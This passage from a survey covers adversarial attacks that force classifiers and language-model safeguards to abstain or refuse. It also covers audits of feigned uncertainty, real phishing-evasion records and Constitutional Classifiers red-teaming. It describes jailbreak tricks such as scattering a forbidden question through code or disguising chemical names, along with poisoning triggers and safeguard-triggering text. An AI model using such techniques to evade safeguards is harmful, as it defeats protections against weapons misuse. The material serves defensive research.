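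No algorithm can do much better for every family. For some families, the expected mistakes and false refusals add up to at least a constant times √(d/n), however many unlabelled inputs the learner sees. Halving the total therefore takes four times as many training examples, compared with about twice as many when test inputs come from the same source as the training examples.

Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on handwritten letters. They trained a classifier on eight lower-case letters, found one example of each letter that it mislabelled, and made 3,000 copies of each example, changing one pixel very slightly in every copy. These copies made up half of the test batch. The simplified method trains a second classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs, and refuses to classify any input that clearly belongs to the test batch. It had a low error rate and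 a low false refusal rate.

SelectiveNet, which judges each input separately, refused 24 percent of the batch and had a reported error rate of 76.8 percent. That error rate presumably covers only the copies, since SelectiveNet mislabelled just 0.02 percent of ordinary letters. The comparison shows the value of looking at a batch, but thousands of near-identical copies are easy to detect. The batch method would have had much less evidence to use if the attacker had sent a single copy.

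Rejectron also needs a routine that finds the best-fitting rule for any set of labelled examples, and this routine can be slow. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first complete algorithms for this setting that remain efficient when each input has many measurements. They cover families of rules such as half-spaces, which divide the inputs with a flat boundary.

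### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Many systems have to answer before the next input arrives. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study this case over T rounds. In each round, the attacker either lets an ordinary input through or injects one of her own. The learner labels the input or abstains, then receives the true label but no indication of whether the input was injected. The attacker can inject any number of inputs but cannot falsify their labels.

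Goel and colleagues count mistakes on all inputs, but refusals only on ordinary ones. Abstaining on an injected input costs nothing.

A learner that must always answer can fail badly here, even on thresholds. Suppose the cut-off is a random number between 0 and 1, and the attacker always submits the midpoint of the range where the cut-off could still lie. The true label is then as unpredictable as a coin toss, so any learner will be wrong about 5,000 times in 10,000 rounds.

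Thresholds become easy to learn when the learner can abstain. The learner keeps track of the highest number known to have the label 0 and the lowest known to have the label 1. It abstains between them and answers everywhere else. Suppose these numbers are 0.40 and 0.75, and the true cut-off is 0.62. The learner correctly labels 0.30 as 0 and 0.90 as 1. If the attacker injects 0.55, the learner abstains and is then told that the label is 0, which narrows the gap to between 0.55 and 0.75. The learner can now label an ordinary input of 0.50, on which it would have abstained before.

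This learner never makes a mistake, because the labels it has seen already settle every answer it gives. To count its false refusals, take the first t ordinary inputs together. The last of them can fall in the gap left by the others only if it is the highest 0 or the lowest 1 of all t. At most two of the t inputs fit that description, and each of the t is equally likely to have come last, so the probability is at most 2/t. (Goel and colleagues print 1/n for the nth ordinary input, but their total of 2 log T fits 2/n.) Over 10,000 ordinary inputs, the expected number of false refusals is at most

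1 + 2/2 + 2/3 + … + 2/10,000 ≈ 18.6.

A million ordinary inputs would raise this only to about 28. Injected inputs can't increase it, because a truthful label can only narrow the gap. The attacker can choose when ordinary inputs arrive, but not their values.

### Accepting a few mistakes

Answering only when certain doesn't work for most families. In the interval example, the true interval may be so short that no ordinary input ever falls into it. Until the learner has seen an example from inside the interval, it can't rule out that a new number lies there. A learner that answers only when certain would therefore refuse every new ordinary input.

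A less conservative learner compares the labels of the nearest known numbers on each side. If they match, it gives the new number that label, and otherwise it abstains. It may answer 0 for a number inside the hidden interval, but that mistake reveals where the interval is. With one interval, it makes this mistake at most once, and the number of false refusals grows only with the logarithm of T.

Goel and colleagues extend this idea to every family with a finite VC dimension d, provided the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. Their algorithm keeps track of the rules that fit all the labels so far. To measure how much these rules can still vary, it calculates ρₖ, the probability that they shatter k fresh ordinary inputs, starting with k = d.

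For each new input, the algorithm computes what ρₖ would become if the label were 0 and if it were 1. If both values would be at least 60 percent of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise it chooses the label that leaves the larger value. If that label is wrong, ρₖ falls to at most 60 percent of what it was. This can't happen many times before ρₖ is negligible, at which point the algorithm lowers k by one. An ordinary input causes an abstention with probability at most 5ρₖ₊₁/ρₖ, which is tiny because ρₖ₊₁ is already negligible.

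Over T rounds, the expected totals are about d² log T mistakes and at most 6d false refusals. With d = 10 and a million rounds, that means roughly 1,400 mistakes and at most 60 false refusals, even if the attacker injected most of the inputs.

### When the learner doesn't know what is ordinary

An operator rarely knows the exact distribution of ordinary inputs, and can't simply estimate it from past traffic because that traffic also contains unmarked injected inputs. Goel and colleagues found algorithms that work without knowing the distribution for families with VC dimension 1 and for boxes with sides parallel to the axes. The algorithms' total number of mistakes and false refusals grows roughly with √T instead of log T.

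Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that √T is unavoidable for some families with VC dimension 1. Their example is a tree in which every branching point has many children, and the true rule labels the points on one hidden path 1 and all others 0. The attacker can divide 10,000 rounds into 100 blocks of 100. In each block, the inputs are drawn at random from the 100 children of the current point on the path, only one of which continues the path. One block, chosen at random, consists of ordinary inputs, and the attacker injects the inputs in the other 99.

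The blocks look alike, so the learner can't tell which one is ordinary. If it always abstains, it wrongly refuses the 100 ordinary inputs. If it answers 0 until it has seen the right child, it makes a mistake in every block where the right child appears at least once, which is about 63 of them. These mistakes don't help it later, since the next block reveals the right child anyway.

Thresholds on a line also have a VC dimension of 1, but they need only about 19 false refusals in 10,000 ordinary inputs, even if the distribution is unknown. The VC dimension therefore doesn't determine how many false refusals are needed when the distribution is unknown.

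*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gives an algorithm for every family with a finite VC dimension. It runs a separate learner for each of many small sets of rounds, as if the inputs in that set were known to be ordinary. At least one of these assumptions is correct, and a voting procedure does nearly as well as the learner that made it. There are about 10³³ ways to choose 10 rounds out of 10,000, and the proof needs much larger sets, so the algorithm shows what is possible in principle but requires too much computation to run as written.

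The table shows how the combined number of mistakes and false refusals grows in each case. The last column gives only the part that depends on T, without constants, extra logarithms or the effect of the VC dimension. A half-plane is a half-space for inputs with two measurements.

| Family of rules | Distribution of ordinary inputs | Attacker | Growth | At one million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
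| Thresholds on a line | Unknown | Reacts to the learner | log T | 14 |
| Any finite VC dimension | Known | Reacts to the learner | log T | 14 |
| Any with VC dimension 1 | Unknown | Reacts to the learner | √T | 1,000 |
| Half-planes | Unknown | Reacts to the learner | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Linear classifiers with any number of measurements | Unknown | Reacts to the learner | T^(3/4) | 31,600 |
| Any finite VC dimension | Unknown | Fixes her inputs in advance | T^(3/4) | 31,600 |

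The factors omitted from Yu and Blanchard's limit on false refusals are d² · (log T)^(5/3). Even with d = 1 and no further constants, the full limit exceeds the total number of inputs, and so rules nothing out, until about half a billion have arrived.

The result in the last row also assumes an unusually weak attacker, who chooses all her inputs before the learner answers any of them. It is an open question whether a similar result holds for every family against an attacker who reacts to the learner's answers.

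Yu and Blanchard also prove that reducing one kind of error can greatly increase the other. For some family with VC dimension 1 and any α between 0 and 1, some attacker can force at least T^α/32 expected mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 expected false refusals. Over 100 million rounds, a learner that expects fewer than three mistakes against every attacker must therefore expect about 500,000 false refusals against one of them. For more complex families, a gap remains between this limit and what their algorithm achieves. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) addresses which trade-offs are the best possible.

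### Noise, drift and complicated rules

All the algorithms above assume that some rule in the family fits every label. One wrong label can make the threshold learner give wrong answers without abstaining. If the cut-off is 0.62 and someone mislabels 0.90 as 0, the learner will answer 0 for every input between 0.62 and 0.90.

*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects inaccuracies in the proofs of Goel and colleagues and extends the threshold result to labels with random errors. Because any single label may be wrong, the learner can't move the edge of the gap each time one arrives, and the difficulty is deciding when it has enough evidence to do so. Heinzler proves limits on the expected mistakes and false refusals for thresholds, but leaves the question open for general families.

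Noise also weakens the guarantees in the batch setting. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule in the family has an error rate of η, no learner can guarantee to keep both its error rate and its false refusal rate below √(η/8), which is about 3.5 percent when η is 1 percent. The error bound in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) also magnifies the effect of imperfect labels, because it multiplies the best rule's training error by a factor greater than 1.

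Ordinary inputs may also drift towards the cut-off over time. The threshold learner would still make no mistakes, but it may refuse far more than 19 of them. If the cut-off itself moves, for instance because a law changes, the learner will make mistakes as well. Refusals may also fall mainly on people who are poorly represented in the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method in such cases, such as classifying gender from photographs of faces.

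The families these proofs handle well are much simpler than an image classifier. A linear classifier that separates odd from even MNIST digits has a VC dimension of 785, one more than the number of pixels. With all 60,000 training images and a test batch of the same size, the batch formula allows up to 66 percent mistakes and 66 percent false refusals. Deep networks are far more flexible than linear classifiers, so an operator would learn even less about them from the formula.

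### Who pays for the free refusals

Yu and Blanchard mention that an abstention might trigger human review. If it does, a person has to review the injected inputs too, because the system can't distinguish them from ordinary ones. An attacker could send 10,000 inputs, starting at the lower edge of the threshold learner's gap and moving inwards in tiny steps, and the learner would abstain on every one. Reviewers would have 10,000 extra cases, but none would count as an error under the model. The learner never abstains on the same value twice, so the attacker would soon run out of values on a scale with 256 levels, but could continue almost indefinitely with finely graded measurements.

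The proof for the batch setting has the same gap. It limits how many ordinary inputs the learner refuses, but allows the learner to refuse every input the attacker replaced. If the attacker replaces half of a batch of 10,000, the review queue could still reach about 5,500 inputs under the 5.4 percent limit.

The threshold learner also depends on these reviews. Goel and colleagues give it the true label after every round, and for a refused input that label would most likely come from a reviewer. If nobody labels the refused inputs, the gap never narrows and the learner keeps refusing. It doesn't need labels for the inputs it answers, because earlier labels already determine them.

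Learners that accept some mistakes learn from them, so somebody has to notice when an answer was wrong. One version of Yu and Blanchard's algorithm receives labels only for the inputs it answered, as does the known-distribution algorithm of Goel and colleagues. A review queue instead provides labels only for the refused inputs, since nobody checks the rest.

Counting every refusal as a loss would make the model more realistic, but the guarantee would no longer hold. Suppose a refusal counts as a tenth of a mistake, and the attacker again submits the midpoint each time. The learner loses half a mistake on average if it guesses and a tenth if it abstains. Over 10,000 injected inputs, it loses at least 1,000 mistakes' worth, and twice as many inputs would double that minimum. No algorithm can avoid this, so a guarantee that holds for any number of attacks has to leave out the work of reviewing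 them.

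## Experiments that force a system to abstain

Some attackers gain when a classifier abstains. A trader wins sales while a rival's listings are stuck in review, and someone with one forged document has a better chance if the reviewer has to read a thousand harmless ones first. Both attackers want legitimate inputs to land in the null class.

Most of the tests and proofs described so far don't penalise a system for forced abstentions, although Chen and colleagues found them very easy to cause on one network.

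### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

Many systems abstain when an estimate of their own uncertainty is too high, so an attacker can go after the estimate and ignore the label. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, describe both directions of this attack with one formula. Let U(x) be the estimated uncertainty for an input x. The attacker looks for the change δ, no larger than ε, that minimises

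γ · U(x + δ).

The attack makes the system overconfident when γ = 1 and underconfident when γ = −1. If the system refuses uncertain inputs, making it underconfident forces it to abstain. The paper's example is a doctor who spends extra time on scans that the software marks as uncertain. An attacker who raises the uncertainty of every scan gives the doctor needless work.

Ledda and colleagues tested only the overconfidence attack and left the other attack for future work. They also proposed studying adversarial training as a defence, which *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) examines.

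Even the overconfidence attack can fill a review queue with legitimate inputs. In one test, Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 CIFAR-10 photographs, the kind the networks had learned to label, with 900 photographs of other objects. Normally, the networks were less certain about the unfamiliar photographs and rejected them first. Once the attack had altered those enough, the networks rejected the familiar ones first. An operator who always sends the least certain tenth of inputs to reviewers would then send them unaltered, legitimate photographs.

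Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, combined the two directions in one attack, which lowers a network's confidence in images that it labels correctly and raises it in images that it mislabels. The attack shrinks each change to an image until the network's label stays the same. Accuracy therefore doesn't change, and an operator who monitors only accuracy won't notice the attack.

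One target was SelectiveNet, the network that learns labelling and rejection together. A version trained on CIFAR-10 labelled 77.8 percent of the test photographs and refused the rest. The attack changed each pixel by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, little more than the smallest step in an eight-bit image. It raised the share of wrong labels among the accepted photographs from 0.67 to 8.29 percent.

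By these percentages, the network accepted 7,780 of 10,000 test photographs and refused 2,220, which formed the review queue. Without abstention, it would have mislabelled 646 of the 10,000. Before the attack, about 52 of those errors were among the accepted photographs, so reviewers would have found the other 594 in the queue. Under attack, about 645 were among the accepted photographs. The queue was as long as before, but the network had labelled nearly every photograph in it correctly.

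Galil and El-Yaniv held coverage fixed for this comparison, so their results don't show how many more photographs a system with a fixed threshold would refuse. Their attack is also demanding, because the attacker alters every input and needs to know the true labels, or at least have another model that predicts them well.

The attacker doesn't need the network's parameters, however. Against a network trained on ImageNet, Galil and El-Yaniv used ten substitute networks to work out how to change each photograph, and used the target network only to check its labels. With the same limit of 0.005 per pixel, the error rate among accepted photographs, averaged over all levels of coverage, rose from 7.0 to 43.7 percent, while accuracy stayed at 76 percent. They also tried the attack on an adversarially trained network and found that the training gave no significant protection.

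### A hidden trigger that makes proofs fail

Some certified systems abstain when the proof for an input fails, and an attacker can cause that failure. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks*, did this with a backdoor, a hidden response that a network learns in training and gives only when an input contains a particular trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign.

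Earlier backdoors made a network give a wrong label, but the one Lorenz and colleagues studied makes its labels impossible to certify near the trigger, whether or not they are correct. They considered an attacker who supplies the finished model, and a weaker one who can only add examples to the training data. With 1 percent of the training data poisoned, the share of inputs that the system could certify fell by up to 95 percentage points. Inputs it could not certify would go to the operator's fallback, such as a human reviewer or a slower program.

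The operator's own tests would not reveal the backdoor, because ordinary test images don't contain the trigger. A false refusal rate measured before deployment is therefore a poor guide to the workload once the attacker starts using the trigger. Lorenz and colleagues adapted several existing defences against backdoors, but these had little or no effect.

### Choosing who gets the case

In the systems considered so far, an input goes to a general review queue when the classifier abstains. Learning to defer replaces that queue with a choice among several experts, who may be people or other models. In the two-stage version, the model and the experts are already fixed, and the designer trains only a router that assigns each input to one of them.

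Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attacked the router in two ways. One attack sends inputs to an unsuitable expert, and the other sends them to an expert the attacker chooses. If a medical service pays specialists per case, the second attack could earn a specialist money by steering extra cases to her.

They tested both attacks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, with one model and three simulated experts. Each expert was right 94 percent of the time on the categories assigned to it, and the third had only a few. The table compares the accuracy of the whole system under an earlier router by Mao and colleagues and under one that Montreuil and colleagues trained to resist attack.

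| Attack on the router | Earlier router | Robust router |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Towards any unsuitable choice | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Towards the first expert | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Towards the second expert | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Towards the weak third expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

The robust router costs almost six points of accuracy without an attack but loses far less under one. Its training loss has two parts for each possible choice j. In symbols, it is

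Φ(r/ρ, x, j) + ν · max over x̂ of ‖Δ(x̂, j) − Δ(x, j)‖.

The first part trains the router r to pick a suitable expert. The second penalizes the largest change that an allowed alteration x̂ can cause in Δ(x, j), which lists the score of choice j minus the score of each other choice. The constants ρ and ν balance the two parts.

Montreuil and colleagues prove that this kind of training is consistent, meaning that, under certain assumptions, a router that comes close to the lowest possible training loss also comes close to the best possible routing under attack. The proof gives no upper limit on how many inputs an attacker can force onto an expert, because even the best possible router may have to send many there.

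Accuracy is also a poor measure of this harm. An attacker who floods a good expert with cases may hardly reduce accuracy in a simulation, because the simulated expert never tires or builds up a backlog. In the CIFAR-100 test, the router's penalty depended only on whether the chosen expert was right, so training did not penalise it for using an expert's time. The theory allows a penalty for each consultation, and a test that used it and reported each expert's caseload would give more information about forced deferrals.

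### Refusals forced on users of language models

Companies that run language models use safeguards to block harmful requests. A safeguard can be a separate model that screens each request, or part of the language model's own training. Research on attacks mostly concerns harmful requests that get through, but Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied an attacker who makes the safeguard block someone else's harmless requests.

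The attacker must first get a short piece of text into the template that the victim's software adds to every request. She might exploit a flaw in the software or persuade people to download a template she has tampered with. A program then searches for text that triggers the safeguard but doesn't look obviously harmful to a person. The service remains intact, but the victim sees only refusals.

An attacker who knew the parameters of Llama Guard 3, an openly available screening model, made it block 97.4 percent of harmless requests by adding about 30 characters of English words. An attacker without the parameters made it block between 51 and 87 percent, depending on where the text appeared in the request. The attack worked best on short requests.

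The attack was less effective against the commercial models, blocking up to 52.7 percent of requests to GPT-3.5 and at most 15.5 percent to GPT-4o. Text built on Llama Guard 3 transferred to GPT-4o in only 0.7 percent of cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better reasoning explains the difference, but they didn't test this.

They also tested an attack that adds examples to a model's fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on data that included 20 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8 percent of harmless requests that contained a harmless-looking trigger sentence, and GPT-4o refused 12.5 percent.

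All these models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current services. When the text appeared at a random position, though, the attack became more effective with each version of Llama Guard, blocking 53.5 percent of requests on the first, 79.6 percent on the second and 83.5 percent on the third. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers had paid too little attention to false alarms.

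They tested two defences originally designed against harmful requests. One makes random changes to the text, and the other adds text that a program has optimised to counter the attack. Both reduced the attack's success, but with either in place the safeguard caught fewer than 30 percent of harmful requests and blocked more than 10 percent of harmless ones, even without an attack.

### An operator who feigns uncertainty

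An operator can also abuse abstention. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) imagine a lender that wants to avoid lending to a certain group. Rejecting these applicants openly could attract a regulator's attention. If the lender instead makes its model output low confidence for them, it can send them through a long review until many give up.

To show that this is feasible, the researchers trained networks to be uncertain about a chosen group. Outside the group, training proceeds as usual. Inside it, the network learns to reproduce a nearly even spread of probabilities. In a task with C classes, the target is

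- ε + (1 − ε)/C for the true label,
- (1 − ε)/C for every other label.

Here ε is the true label's small lead in probability, not a perturbation size. With two classes and ε = 0.2, the target probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. A lender that abstains when confidence is below 0.7 would therefore refuse nearly everyone in the group, but the more probable label would usually still be right. Auditors who checked accuracy would find nothing wrong, and the lender could keep using the predictions privately.

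A regulator can't detect the feigned uncertainty by asking the lender to prove that it ran its model correctly, because the uncertainty is in the model's parameters. Rabanser and colleagues instead look for a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated model is right about 60 percent of the time when its confidence is 60 percent. Suppose an auditor finds 200 applicants for whom the model's confidence is about 60 percent. A well-calibrated model would classify about 120 of them correctly. If the model classifies about 188 correctly, its accuracy is 94 percent, which is 34 percentage points higher than its confidence.

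The lender may not want to reveal its model, so the check uses zero-knowledge proofs. These let one party prove a statement about secret data without revealing anything else about the data. The check has four steps:

1. The lender commits to its model cryptographically, so that it can't swap in another one during the audit.
2. For each example in a reference set, it proves that this model produced the stated confidence and label.
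3. The protocol groups the examples by confidence and adds up the correct labels in each group.
4. The lender proves that accuracy and average confidence differ by less than a public limit in every group. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

The table shows three of the tests. The average gap covers all examples, and the largest effect should appear in the confidence range the dishonest operator targeted.

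| Data and targeted group | Group's share of the data | Accuracy, before and after | Average gap, before and after | Gap in the targeted range | Time per example for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans: under 35, low credit score, home-improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.9, 2.9 points | 11.4 points | 0.42 s |
| Income: married, in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 1.1, 2.3 points | 9.2 points | 0.73 s |
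| Age from faces: white men | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 6.7, 17.3 points | 32.9 points | 333 s |

The protocol checks each confidence range separately because an average over all the data can hide a large gap in one range. In the loan data, the targeted applicants make up so little of the data that the average gap stays below 3 points, although the gap in their own range is four times as large.

A failed check doesn't prove dishonesty. The honest face model had an average gap of 6.7 points, more than twice that of the dishonest loan model, so an auditor can't use one limit for every task. Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating a failure as a reason to investigate.

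A pass can also be misleading, because the reference set must contain enough people from the targeted group. Detection got worse as the researchers removed those people. An auditor who doesn't know which group to suspect may include too few of them, and a lender that supplies the reference set can leave them out on purpose.

The lender could also make its model bad at judging the group, for instance by leaving their data out of training. The model's low confidence would then match its low accuracy, and it would pass the check. An audit of accuracy for each group might reveal this, but the lender could blame a lack of data. The check also relies on the probabilities of ordinary classes. A lender could train the model to assign these applicants to a separate null class, and the auditor would then need to know which label the model would otherwise have given them.

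Running time and communication are also limits for large models. At the rates in the table, a reference set of 10,000 loan applications takes about 70 minutes on a laptop, while 10,000 faces would take 39 days and require nearly 13 terabytes of communication.

### Limiting senders and checking the queue

Montreuil, Zhang, Lorenz and their colleagues tested defences that change the model, its training or its inputs. An operator could also limit how many refused inputs each sender may submit, charge for reviews, or have people check only a random sample of the queue. The experiments give only indirect evidence about these measures, but they show where some would go wrong.

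A rate limit helps against an attacker who floods a service from a few accounts. It helps less against an attacker with many accounts, and not at all against a sticker on a road sign, which involves no account. It would do harm in the attack on language-model templates, where the refused requests come from the victim, because a limit on refused requests would lock out the person the attacker wanted to silence.

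Charging the sender has the same flaw, since the victim would pay. If the operator instead took a deposit and returned it whenever a reviewer found the input legitimate, the attacker would usually get her money back, because a slightly altered photograph looks legitimate to a reviewer. In the lender's case, a charge would even reward the operator for pretending to be uncertain.

Having reviewers check only a sample of the refused inputs caps their work but leaves most of those inputs unanswered, including legitimate ones. Sampling is more useful for detecting an attack. If the system records the label it would have given each refused input, reviewers can compare it with their own. In the SelectiveNet example, a random sample of 100 refused photographs would contain about 27 wrong labels on an ordinary day and almost none under attack. A sample of 200 accepted photographs would contain one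 or two wrong labels on an ordinary day and about 17 under attack.

The same comparison could expose a dishonest lender, since the labels its model withholds would be right too often. But the lender has no reason to make the comparison, and an outside auditor would need access to both the withheld labels and the applicants' outcomes. A loan's outcome may take years to emerge, and there will never be one if the applicant gave up during the review.

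## Records from deployed systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers played the attacker and decided how much she knew, how far she could alter an input and when she gave up. A company that runs a classifier faces people who want money or forbidden information and will use whatever works. Records of what these people do are scarce. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two reports for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

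### A month of uncertain phishing pages

The researchers turned to a security company for a fuller record. The company detects phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. Its software combines several image classifiers, including one that identifies logos and another that looks for forms for the visitor to fill in. Together they produce a score for how likely the page is to be phishing. If the score is clear, the software blocks or allows the page by itself. Otherwise, an analyst examines a screenshot, and the company uses the analyst's answer to improve the software.

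In July 2022 the software analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. The researchers looked only at the 40 web domains that phishers targeted most that month. For those domains, the software had sent analysts 9,174 uncertain pages, or about 300 a day. If "hundreds of thousands" means between 200,000 and a million, the software abstained on roughly 1 to 5 percent of pages.

Two of the researchers looked through the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100. By then they had viewed 4,600, so about 2 percent of these uncertain pages were possibly adversarial. At that rate, the whole queue would have contained about 200. The other 4,500 pages they viewed were merely unfamiliar. Some showed a logo the software had never seen, and others had a background that changes often, as Netflix's does.

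Apruzzese and colleagues' count shows that attempts to confuse the classifiers caused very little of the workload. It gives no false refusal rate, because an unfamiliar page can still be a phishing page and they don't report how many of the 4,500 were phishing pages. For the same reason, it doesn't show that analysts wasted 98 percent of their time.

The attempts were simple. Of the 100 pages, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo and 20 cropped part of the picture. Sixteen left out the company's name, 13 left out the logo, 12 used a different logo and 11 stretched it. Fewer pages stacked several forms or images, put a pattern behind the logo, or misspelled words such as "password". The counts add up to 147, so many pages must have combined several tricks.

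Phishers have blurred, cropped and stretched images for decades to make the text in them hard for software to read. They don't need to calculate anything about the classifier to do this. These changes are easy to see, unlike those in most laboratory attacks, but the phishers relied on visitors not to care. A classifier that resists every change of up to 8/255 per pixel is not guaranteed to resist the removal of a logo, which changes some pixels by far more than that.

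Attackers have an economic reason to keep their methods simple. Apruzzese and colleagues cite the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thinks computing an adversarial example takes few resources compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks with no common pattern for defenders to recognise. He also asks why a company should prioritise adversarial examples when many attacks of more common kinds already get past its detectors.

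### Pages that never reached an analyst

This record comes from one firm in one month, and the researchers judged the pages by eye. They concede that they can't rule out a gradient-based attack behind some of the 100 pages, since only the attacker could confirm how she made a page. The system also abstained based on a score, so the record provides no evidence about a null class trained on attacks.

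A more serious gap is that the researchers looked only at pages the software was uncertain about. Attacks that made it confident a page was harmless would not appear in the queue, however common they were.

The same paper analyses a competition that shows this is possible. In 2021 the organisers gave contestants ten phishing pages and access to seven detectors. They had to rewrite each page's code so that the page looked the same in a browser but received a phishing probability below 0.1. Four teams managed this for all ten pages on all seven detectors. A system that sent every page with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 to an analyst would have allowed all of these pages without review.

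The teams needed between 320 and 9,982 queries, but the number of queries was a poor measure of effort. The winners, two scientists at the security company Kaspersky, used the fewest queries but submitted their last pages on day 42. A person working alone used 608 queries and finished on day 12.

Contestants saw the detector's probability after every query, which ordinary phishers cannot do. To learn anything about the commercial detector, a phisher would have to subscribe to the company's product, visit her own page and wait to see whether it appeared on the blocklist. The competition therefore shows that people can make detectors give wrong answers with high confidence, but not how often phishers do so.

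### Doubt that leads to a CAPTCHA

An uncertain classifier doesn't have to send every case to a person. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, also describe how Facebook fights spam. An attacker who wants to post a forbidden picture has to get past four layers of defence:

1. The automation layer checks whether a program is performing the action. It stops anyone who sends many queries in a short time, as attacks that rely on repeated queries do.
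2. The access layer checks whether the sender obtained permission to post legitimately, or is using a fake or stolen account.
3. The activity layer looks for behaviour that differs from that of normal users, such as unusually fast posting.
4. The application layer examines the content for nudity, hate speech and other forbidden material. It contains the kind of deep network that researchers usually attack.

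A layer can pass on an uncertain result. For example, if the fake-account detector flags an account as suspicious but with too little confidence to block it, Facebook may lower the number of actions the account can take in a given time. When a layer classifies an action as malicious, a separate program selects the response. It may ban the user, remove the content, wait, or show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that is easy for people and hard for programs.

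Such responses change how much time a false refusal takes. A CAPTCHA takes a legitimate user a few seconds and a reviewer no time, so an operator can show one at a level of suspicion that would otherwise send reviewers more cases than they could handle. It also offers some protection against people who trigger refusals on purpose to keep reviewers busy. However, a CAPTCHA only tests whether the sender is a person, so it can't determine whether a picture is allowed or stop a human spammer.

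The layers also limit what an attacker can learn. She usually can't tell which layer stopped her, and the same post may get different responses at different times. This would hamper the patient search that Carlini and Wagner used against the outlier class. But the paper doesn't report error rates for any layer or how many legitimate users had to solve a CAPTCHA or wait, so it doesn't show how well the design works.

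### Filters on language models

The companies that run language models have published more about refusals. Their safeguards block requests that look like misuse, however confident the model is in its answer, rather than abstaining when a label is uncertain. When they block a harmless request, known as a false refusal, the immediate burden falls on the user instead of a reviewer.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe such a filter for Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. The filter is meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The designers start with a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules for what content is allowed and forbidden. A language model writes thousands of examples of both kinds, and other programs translate, rephrase and disguise them. The designers then train two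 classifiers on the results. One reads the user's request, and the other reads Claude's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway through.

About 183 of the 405 people invited to test a prototype by attacking it took an active part. The attackers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

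The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public website, which is too much for a practical service. An improved version for the same topics refused 1.74 percent. Another version, trained only to block information about chemical weapons, refused 0.38 percentage points more than Claude did without it, or about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000. It also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent.

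The human attackers had worked only on the prototype. In automated tests, the chemical-weapons version blocked more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for Claude without classifiers. The prototype's impressive result against people therefore can't be credited to the new version, which is the one with the tolerable refusal rate. The automated tests don't show what a person who studied the new version could do.

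### A cheaper filter with both figures

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report both a refusal rate on live traffic and a test by human attackers for the successor. They began by looking for weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question through computer code and ask Claude to reassemble it, or have Claude call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" in its answer. A classifier that reads only the answer would not flag that phrase. The researchers therefore had one classifier read the request and the answer together, which worked better but took 50% more compute.

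A two-stage design recovered the cost. A very simple classifier called a linear probe scores each exchange, using internal numbers that Claude's network produces as it writes and would otherwise discard. If the score is high, a larger classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two results. This resembles abstention more than the older filter did, because the probe sends the cases it can't settle to another classifier, though not to a person.

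In December 2025 the researchers ran the system on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, in which a system judges requests without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the larger classifier, and the complete system would have refused 0.05 percent. Out of a million queries, that is about 55,000 referrals and 500 refusals. A company that used human reviewers instead of the larger classifier would need to pay for about 55,000 reviews per million queries.

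The table gives results for four designs. The second column compares each design's extra computing with the older design's. The third counts attacks that drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Extra computing, relative to the older design | Serious attacks found | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
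| Older design, request and answer read separately | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are large. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1 percent to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

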